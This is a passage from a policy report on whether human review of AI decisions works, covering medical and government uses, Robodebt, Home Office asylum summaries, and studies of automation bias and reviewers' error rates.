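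Sampling in phase three would not reliably find the remaining errors. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and ten are dangerous. A random check of 5 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten, and a check of 10 per cent still has about a 35 per cent chance. These figures assume that the reviewing doctor recognises every error she sees. The company would do better to check more of the riskier prescriptions and track patient outcomes, such as hospital admissions soon after a renewal.

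It would also make sense to decide drug by drug when to end review. The pilot's list includes vitamin D and hay fever tablets, but also flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can itself cause dangerous ones. A few hundred good results might justify ending review for the hay fever tablets, but they would be very weak evidence about flecainide, especially if only one or two patients took it. If Doctronic replaced the underlying AI model, doctors would need to review a new batch, because the earlier results would come from a different system.

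The FDA is considering similar questions for devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market yet uses it in a regulated way. In August the agency published a discussion paper. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the evidence a company needs would depend on how independently the software acts, up to fully autonomous action, and how much harm a wrong output could do.

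According to the law firm Katten, the paper also suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on how doctors train. The software would first be tested outside the clinic, and its performance would then have to be confirmed in clinical use. Junior doctors gain independence in a similar way, but they keep their training when they change hospitals, whereas an update can suddenly change how every copy of a software product behaves.

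The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. That position is reasonable when a doctor cannot check the output, but harder to defend when the company has shown her the basis for a recommendation and she has had time to read it.

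## Government: an official who decides and gives reasons

A bad decision by a government department is harder to escape than one by a lender, because a borrower can try another bank but an asylum seeker in the UK can apply only to the Home Office. The law also puts limits on officials that it does not put on most firms.

A department has only the powers that the law gives it, and statutes usually give each power to a particular minister or official, whose staff may exercise it. If software decides instead, a court may conclude that nobody with the power made a decision.

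In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office had sent a taxpayer a letter, which software produced from a template, saying that a lump sum would settle his debt and the interest on it. He paid, and the office then demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The rule that a human must decide worked against the taxpayer here, because it let the tax office go back on its letter.

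Officials must also often give people reasons for their decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, and that whoever decides should state the reasons and the evidence for the decision. People need these reasons so that they know what to appeal against, and judges need them to check that the official used a power lawfully. Writing the reasons down may also help an official notice when she has no good basis for a decision.

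### The United States: oversight without approval

The main US rules for federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's office. The memo imposes duties on agencies but creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot rely on the memo itself to challenge a decision.

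Most of the duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including judging eligibility for benefits, detecting benefit fraud and preparing risk assessments in asylum cases. An agency that disagrees about a particular system must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer.

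Agencies have some room to interpret the words "principal basis". If officials suspend nearly every benefit claim that software flags as suspicious, the flag is clearly a principal basis for the suspension. If they investigate each flagged claim first, the agency can argue that it used the flag only to decide which claims to investigate. Human oversight does not exempt a system, but an agency may gain much the same effect as an exemption by overstating its officials' contribution. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's judges dealt with a similar problem by asking how heavily lenders relied on the score.

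For high-impact AI, an agency must at least:

- test the system before deployment;
- assess its impact, with comments from someone in the agency who did not help develop it and a signature from the person accepting the risk;
- monitor it, including through periodic human review;
- train the people who use it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"; and
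- let users and the public comment on it.

None of these practices requires an official to approve each output. Vought's memo gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for approval would be impractical. Stopping someone's housing support is rarely so urgent, but the memo does not require prior approval there either, so the person might not get a human review until after it has stopped.

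An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver annually, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices.

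Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses.

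Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor published an update. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and search for a biometric match.

Some agencies instead relabeled systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. The new labels may well be right, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision. But relabeling a system exempts it from all the minimum practices at once, so an agency that can justify the change has little need for waivers. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use.

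New York passed a stricter law for its state agencies. The LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, originally required continuing "meaningful human review" whenever agencies used automated systems to deliver public assistance or in other matters that materially affect people's rights or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits and have authority to change its decisions. An amendment in February 2025 reduced the law largely to disclosure requirements. Agencies must publish the automated tools they use for employment decisions, and the state's technology office keeps an inventory of AI systems. A benefit claimant may learn from the inventory that a tool exists, but the inventory requirement does not oblige an official to review her case.

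### Canada: a score that decides who decides

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets the human's role according to the stakes of the decision. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the directive, so it binds federal departments even though it is not a statute. It covers software that makes administrative decisions or only produces assessments for officials to use.

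| Impact level | Likely effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Software |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | Software |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and continuing | A person |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and permanent | A person |

A department finds the level by completing a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. One set of answers produces a raw impact score, and another produces a score for the precautions the department has taken. If the precautions earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. A final score of up to 25 per cent of the maximum puts the system at Level I, up to 50 per cent at Level II and up to 75 per cent at Level III.

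A hypothetical system that decides whether people on sickness benefit remain eligible would collect points because the claimants are vulnerable, the data are sensitive, the software replaces an official's judgement, and people who lose the payment can lose their home. A raw score of 58 per cent would place the system at Level III, where an official must make every final decision.

The department then consults outside groups, tests for bias and sets up an appeal process, which earns it 85 per cent of the points for precautions. This qualifies it for a 15 per cent deduction, which lowers its score from 58 to 49.3 per cent. That puts the software in Level II, where it is allowed to stop payments by itself. The precautions may have made errors less likely, but the claimants are just as ill, and a wrongly stopped payment does them as much harm as before.

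A system can drop from Level III to Level II this way if its raw score is between 51 and about 58 per cent. One that scored 70 would fall only to 59.5 and stay at Level III. Even at Level II, a claimant who loses the benefit is entitled to an explanation and must be able to challenge the decision. The directive is unusually clear about when a person must decide, but a department whose system scores near the threshold can change whether that requirement applies, even though the stakes of the decision remain the same.

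### The United Kingdom: control at the right stage

The UK Government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for departments. The fourth is to have meaningful human control "at the right stage". Under this principle, people should validate high-risk decisions that AI influences. Where a reply must be immediate, as with a chatbot, departments should exercise control at other points, such as by testing the system thoroughly before release.

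The Playbook is only guidance, but its wording covers more decisions than the safeguards in the UK's 2025 data Act, because it includes those that AI influences but a person actually makes.

Under Scottish guidance, a reviewer needs to be able to understand, challenge and override an AI output. The authority to override is of little use to an official who has nothing to compare the output with, like the loan officer who sees only a credit score.

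### Robodebt: taking people out of the calculation

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The government compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Before 2016, an official looked into the case when the figures did not match and could ask the employer for details. From 2016, an automated system instead told the recipient to explain the difference online, sometimes for work they had done years earlier.

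If the recipient did not reply or no longer had the payslips, the system generally divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. From her annual income of A$26,000, the system would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

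Entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, charged to Deanna Amato, was invalid. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". It heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

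Removing officials took away a limit on the number of mistakes. When staff examined the discrepancies, the department pursued about 20,000 a year. At its busiest, the automated system sent about that many notices in a week.

It is much less clear that putting officials back would have fixed the scheme. Staff had sometimes averaged income by hand before Robodebt, and an official told to check the software's division by 26 would have approved the woman's debt. A duty to give proper reasons would have been more useful, because the official would have had to name the evidence that she earned A$1,000 in a particular fortnight, and no such evidence existed.

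Some members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals did ask for that evidence. One of them, Terry Carney, ruled several times in 2017 that averaging income did not establish a debt. This helped the people who had appealed, but the rulings were not published. The department did not appeal against them and continued averaging other people's income.

### Asylum summaries: a person still decides

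Caseworkers at the UK Home Office still decide asylum claims, but two AI tools have changed what they read. Asylum Policy Search answers their questions about conditions in a claimant's country. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of the asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital rights group Open Rights Group, found that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o. All caseworkers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026.

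The main official evidence is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which covers pilots between May and December 2024.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Accuracy | Specialists removed 9% of summaries as inaccurate or incomplete | 5% of surveyed users were not confident in it |
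| Effect on quality of decisions | None apparent in a sample | None apparent in a sample |

The accuracy figures are not comparable, because specialists checked the summaries, while the search figure is based only on users' opinions. The Home Office's finding that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries comes from a survey that only 26 people answered, so it represents about six people.

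The result on quality has a more serious limitation. Specialists checked every summary and removed the bad ones before any caseworker could use them, so the pilot could not show how caseworkers would decide with the 9 per cent that were removed.

After the pilot, that check no longer covered every case. Open Rights Group found that Home Office experts examined 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, and that the error rate in such samples was higher than in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 summaries (22 per cent) failed the department's checks. If the sample was random, the true failure rate is probably between 17 and 28 per cent. The department has not published its marking form, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures could have affected a decision.

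### The lawyers' case and the government's reply

The campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned a joint legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, and published it in March 2026. The opinion starts from the premise that a caseworker must consider every material fact. If she relies on an AI summary that leaves one out, her decision may be unlawful even though she made it herself. The opinion is based on public information, and no court has ruled on its argument.

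The lawyers also argue that:

- the Home Office has a heightened duty to investigate how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions;
- fairness requires it to tell claimants about the tools and show them the generated summaries; and
- an assessment that overlooks evidence may lack the rigour that human rights law demands when someone could face torture on return.

They doubt the department's assurance that the tools do not replace any part of the decision, and ask where the saving comes from if a caseworker must read the entire transcript to confirm that the summary is accurate. They suspect that caseworkers rely materially on the summaries, since there would otherwise be little point in having them.

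In the pilot, the tool saved 23 minutes, or 32 per cent of the usual time, so reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without it and 49 with it. Someone could read a fairly long transcript in 49 minutes. Users described the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker who read the transcript last month may only need a reminder. But the participants logged their own times, and the results do not show whether they saved time on reading transcripts for the first time or on rereading them.

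In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament on 28 April 2026, the minister Alex Norris said caseworkers are "required to read all evidence and case notes" before deciding a claim. Routine quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. This answers one of the lawyers' complaints, that they could find no clear instruction to consider the original material, but it doesn't show that caseworkers follow the instruction.

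Asked about the AI Playbook, Norris replied that the department follows government guidance but that the pilots predated the Playbook. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* treats this as confirmation that the Home Office did not follow the Playbook, but his answer did not go that far. However, he did not mention that both tools reached all caseworkers after the Playbook was published, when the department could have applied it. In another answer, Norris confirmed that the Home Office gives claimants no details of the tools it uses.

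Outside scrutiny has been limited. In June, the ICO ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a freedom of information decision, that the department could withhold information about how it evaluated the pilots. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing what to inspect next year. The Home Office repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

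### Whether reading a summary is reviewing the case

The Home Office has a human in the loop for the asylum decision, but the AI-generated summary starts to influence the caseworker as soon as she reads it. According to Open Rights Group, caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. That is compatible with the minister's answer, because caseworkers can read both documents without comparing them. The department's coding standard requires a qualified person to approve AI-assisted code before it goes live, but a summary of someone's account of torture can reach a caseworker without such approval.

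Comparing the summary with the transcript matters most when the summary has left something out. Suppose a man says on page 3 of his transcript that he lost his job before leaving his country. On page 38, in reply to a question about his brother, he mentions that the police searched their house for his political leaflets. A summary that includes the job but not the leaflets still reads well, as does a doctor's AI-drafted note that omits a symptom, but it makes him look like someone who left to find work.

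If she interviewed him herself, she may remember the leaflets. If a colleague did, she may read the summary first and then skim page 38 because she thinks she already knows the case. She would still believe she had followed the instruction to read everything. The public policy scholar Ben Green has criticised human oversight policies for lending legitimacy to flawed tools, and a signature on this man's refusal would have that effect.

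Changes of wording can also harm a claimant's case. Johari (2026) argues that a generative model reconstructs testimony instead of retrieving it. Caseworkers often judge a claimant's credibility partly by whether the details are consistent. If the man said he was in hiding for "about a month" and the summary gives four weeks, a later document that mentions 35 days may seem to contradict him.

A caseworker who reads only the summary is therefore reviewing just the facts that the software selected, in the software's words. She reviews the case itself if she also reads the transcript closely enough to find what the summary missed. The Home Office could make this easier by adding page references, which the designers left out of the pilot to keep the tool simple. References would help her check the summary's statements but would not lead her to the leaflets. The legal opinion suggests software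 that labels transcript passages by subject, which would at least send her to the man's own words, though it could also miss page 38.

The man is the person most likely to notice the omission. Showing him the summary before the decision would take some time, often require an interpreter, and might use up part of the 23 minutes. The department could also measure the problem by removing an important fact from each summary in a sample and counting how many caseworkers still find it in the transcript. The pilot's interviews could not show how often caseworkers miss such facts, because a caseworker who never noticed a missing fact would sincerely report that the summary had not influenced her.

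Written reasons are a weaker safeguard against incomplete summaries than they would have been against Robodebt. An official required to give reasons under Robodebt would have had no evidence for an averaged income. A caseworker relying on an incomplete summary can still write a coherent refusal, and only someone who compared it with the transcript would notice what was missing. An auditor could check for such omissions by taking a sample of refusals, marking every passage in each transcript that supports the claimant, and counting how many the caseworker addressed.

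## How well people catch AI errors

Most of the rules described so far assume that a person who examines an AI output will notice when it is wrong and put it right. As an argument for making review mandatory, this has four premises:

1. The system makes errors.
2. A reviewer can detect them.
3. The reviewer will act on what they detect.
4. The corrections are worth more than the good outputs the reviewer wrongly overrules.

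Nobody seriously disputes that AI systems make mistakes, although their error rate affects the value of review more than one might expect. Researchers have tested the other premises, mainly in medicine and recruitment. Many of their experiments used now-outdated models, but the researchers were mostly studying the people using them.

### Mistakes in documents

Reviewers are good at catching obvious errors. *For the record*, a survey of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, so the reader notices it.

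Newer tools write fluent summaries, which can omit a symptom without leaving a visible gap. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts. There were probably more omissions than the physicians reported, because they could only report the ones they noticed.

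Doctors frequently change names, doses and test details in AI-drafted notes, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* These edits don't show how many errors they left in.

Careful correction also takes time. In one simulation covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 25 notes to approve would need almost two hours. Dartmouth College researchers used 146,000 real conversations to study AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Doctors who lose time this way have good reason to stop using the tool, or to stop reading the drafts properly.

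People also miss many errors when they review documents without AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor after the debtor failed to respond. Court staff spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements in about 55 pages of documents. The audit found that 4 per cent of the judgments should not have been granted and that another 10 per cent of cases contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

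The same researchers then asked 66 law students to review cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation and highlighted the passages in the court papers that supported it. Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster. The assistant helped most with requirements that involved searching many pages. The students had more time than court staff do, so the experiment does not show what would happen at four minutes a case.

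The highlighted passages matter because they make answers easier to check. A list of references at the end of an answer may discourage checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which users took the mere presence of citations, or a fluent style, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

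Bauer argues that Article 14 of the EU AI Act cannot prevent automation bias, and cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Each clinician diagnosed the same 200 cases twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart. The researchers attributed 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI help to automation bias, meaning that the clinician was right alone but wrong after seeing an incorrect AI diagnosis.

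This figure is a share of the errors, of which there were only 290 in 8,000 readings. Wrong advice misled a clinician 132 times, while correct advice helped one avoid an error 833 times. Average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent.

The AI was wrong in about 9 per cent of readings. The clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in roughly two thirds of these, compared with more than three quarters when they worked alone. They rejected a correct AI diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time. Overall, the clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone.

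The clinicians had little insight into their own mistakes. All 20 interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. The researchers had warned everyone not to rely on diagnoses marked as low-confidence, but these misled the clinicians most often. Clinicians without training in sports medicine were much more easily swayed than the specialists.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms far less accurately when an AI suggestion was wrong. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,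 the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

Knowing how language models fail does not seem to be enough to protect people from their errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial for which researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

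Physicians who received faulty AI advice on three of six patients scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six patients, so the loss on the three with faulty advice may have been about twice as large.

However, the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap must come from good advice helping the other physicians, not from bad advice doing harm. A lower score also does not prove that anyone accepted an error uncritically, since a physician who rejected the faulty recommendation still had to find the right diagnosis unaided.

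These experiments could understate or overstate how well people catch AI errors in ordinary work. Nobody's health was at stake, so participants may have taken less care than they would with a patient. But the AI suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, which gave participants many more chances to become suspicious.

### Discrimination that one file does not reveal

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would correct discriminatory recommendations. About 1,400 banking or human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

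Participants in this experiment rejected 45 per cent of the AI's recommendations, but this did not reduce discrimination because they did not single out the biased advice. A bank that saw its staff reject as many would probably conclude that they were reviewing recommendations vigorously. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. A fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not nationality bias.

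Carelessness is not the only reason people miss AI errors, since some errors are visible only across many decisions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American hiring experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. If the AI recommended three white candidates, a participant could find nothing wrong with any of them. Only someone with the results of many vacancies could detect the pattern, like the analyst in the earlier example of a bank refusing cross-border workers.

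### Whether two are better than one

The best theoretical case for review is that people and software make different mistakes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that if a person misses 20 per cent of hazards and an AI misses 30 per cent, both will miss only 6 per cent of them, provided that their errors are independent.

Automation bias undermines that condition. Suppose the person sees the AI's all-clear before looking, and therefore misses 60 per cent of the hazards the AI missed. The combined failure rate is then 18 per cent, hardly better than the person's rate when working alone.

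A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered more than 100 studies of people working with AI. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results on creative tasks and worsen them on decisions. It also improved results when the person was better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better.

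An intuitive explanation for that last result is that someone who is worse than the AI at a task will often be wrong about when to overrule it. But a person and an AI who together do worse than the better of the two can still do better than the person alone, so the finding is a stronger argument against adding a reviewer to a very good system than against giving an AI tool to a doctor.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that physicians gained little or nothing from a language model's good advice. They gave half of a group of 50 physicians access to the model. Those physicians scored 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

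Later results are mixed. The law students reviewing debt cases became faster and more accurate with AI help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI's confidence was low, the kind a sensible organisation would pass to a person. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right. On those it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so the AI's errors did not clearly make people less accurate.

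AI models are much better now than they were in the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. If the pattern they found still holds, reviewers now have less to add on any task where the model has overtaken them. Reviewers may also try less hard. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have more reason to delegate their judgement when an AI seems very good, and that a lower-quality AI may sometimes produce better joint results. A hospital that buys a better system might therefore reasonably expect less from the doctor who checks it.

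### What the rejected outputs cost

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that anyone who measures how well people catch AI errors must also measure how often they leave correct output alone, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2 per cent are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors but also reject 3 per cent of the good outputs. In the second column of results, the reviewers are the same but the system errs a tenth as often.

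| | 2% of outputs wrong | 0.2% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 12 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 8 |
| Good outputs rejected | 294 | About 299 |
| Share of rejections that were right | 29% | 4% |

Reviewers wrongly reject about 2.5 good outputs for each error they catch at the higher error rate, and 25 at the lower rate. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of good outputs rejected, the number of wrongful rejections per caught error is *f*(1 − *e*) ÷ *de*. This number grows quickly as errors become rarer, unless reviewers get better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

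Whether it is worth rejecting some correct outputs to catch more errors depends on how much harm the errors and the unnecessary rejections do. If the errors are dangerous prescriptions and a rejection means that a pharmacist phones the patient, 25 unnecessary calls are worth making to prevent one poisoning. If the errors are slightly wrong interest rates and a rejection means that the applicant gets no loan, even 2.5 unnecessary rejections for each error prevented may be too many.

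Reviewers' time also costs money. At five minutes per output, 10,000 reviews take 833 hours, or about seven hours per error caught in the first case and 69 in the second.

The result depends heavily on the 3 per cent rate of wrongly rejecting correct outputs. Clinicians in the knee experiment caught about 67 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly rejected about 0.7 per cent of its correct diagnoses. At those rates, if 2 per cent of 10,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers would catch 134 errors and reject about 70 good outputs. An organisation that doesn't know its own reviewers' rates cannot tell whether they reject more good outputs than bad ones.

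Reviewers would probably catch fewer than 60 per cent of the errors once errors became so rare. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that having several people check the same item may not solve this, because the low rate biases all of them in the same direction.

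If the reviewers were less inclined to reject outputs, they would wrongly reject fewer good ones but miss more errors. Suppose they caught 30 per cent of the errors and rejected 1 per cent of the good outputs. They would then catch six of the 20 errors and reject about 100 good outputs. They would reject about 17 good outputs for each error caught, down from 25, but 14 errors would get through.

A second review of every rejected output can reduce the number of good outputs lost, with little extra work. In the first example, another reviewer would examine 414 outputs, about 4 per cent of the total, and could restore many of the good ones. This would not catch the 80 errors that the first reviewer approved.

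### Green and Elish: legitimacy and blame

In a 2022 article that Wilson and colleagues quote, Ben Green argues that human oversight policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If the assumption is false, the policies fail to catch errors, and they also let a government agency adopt a flawed algorithm without showing that it is fit for use, because the agency can point to the official who signs each decision. The policy then "legitimizes" a system that people might otherwise have rejected, and gives the agency a way to escape responsibility for the harm.

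The argument depends on what the agency would do without the requirement. Requiring review makes things worse if the agency would otherwise have abandoned the algorithm, but even poor review may help if it would have run the algorithm with nobody checking. Michigan ran its fraud system MIDAS that way, and the findings that involved a person were wrong much less often than the fully automated ones. Many of them were still wrong, though, so Green's point still applies.

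Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even though that person may have had little control over what the machine did. She calls this person the "moral crumple zone".

Suppose a clerk with 72 seconds per application approves a refusal based on someone else's debt. The lender might retrain or dismiss the clerk without changing the model or the workload. The next clerk would make the same mistake, or might protect herself by rejecting anything that looked unusual. If fear of blame raised reviewers' wrongful rejections from 3 to 6 per cent, they would reject 588 good outputs in the first example instead of 294.

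Elish's and Green's arguments complement each other. An agency can more easily claim that a person was in control if it has someone to hold responsible, and it has less reason to improve a system whose failures count as that person's mistakes.

### Contesting decisions and deterring carelessness

One reply to these critics is that review has other purposes, such as giving people someone to argue with. If a borrower says that a debt is not hers, the reviewer can test that claim against her evidence, which is easier than searching the file for an unknown error.

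But this benefit comes mostly from the right to contest, not from having someone approve each output in advance. It also reaches few people. In the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied, defendants responded in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases.

Another reply is that review deters carelessness, because people take more care when they expect to answer for a result. Bauer would put this pressure on the company that offers human oversight as part of its service. Customers cannot tell from a good output whether anyone could have corrected a bad one, so the company's promise to pay when the service fails may be the only credible sign that someone could. That promise is a weak sign if the company could not afford to pay or courts would not enforce it.

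Making the company pay also addresses part of Elish's concern, because the company, unlike the clerk, can change the workload or replace the model. It does not help with harms that nobody discovers, so a lender has little to fear from wrongly refusing an applicant who never learns why.

### Designs that help reviewers

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own state (such as not being exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly. Most review rules cover the power to intervene and many cover knowledge, but they rarely mention boredom.

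The researchers gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or the kinds of answer they knew the AI graded poorly. That approach makes sense for exam marks, but a lender using it would also need to check a sample of its other decisions, because an AI can be confidently wrong about an easy case.

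*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. This keeps the reviewer's judgement independent, which makes it valuable as a second opinion, and shows later whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind. But the reviewer has to do the whole task, so the organisation loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The method suits reading a mammogram better than checking an AI-drafted letter, because the reviewer would have to write their own letter first. A hospital could also use it on a random tenth of cases to measure how far its doctors' judgements shift when they see the AI's answer.

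**Making checks easy.** Explanations of AI outputs don't reliably help reviewers catch errors. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI models reduced clinicians' accuracy, and image-based explanations did not offset the harm. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests that the highlighted court papers are a better aid to reviewers than a paragraph justifying the AI's output.

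**Warning about doubtful outputs.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. As in the 2025 trial, three of six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

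The traffic light averaged the judgements of three other language models, so the physicians were partly relying on more AI. The light would stay green for an error that all three models shared. The trial also tested both parts of the warning together, so it cannot show whether the benchmark figure helped.

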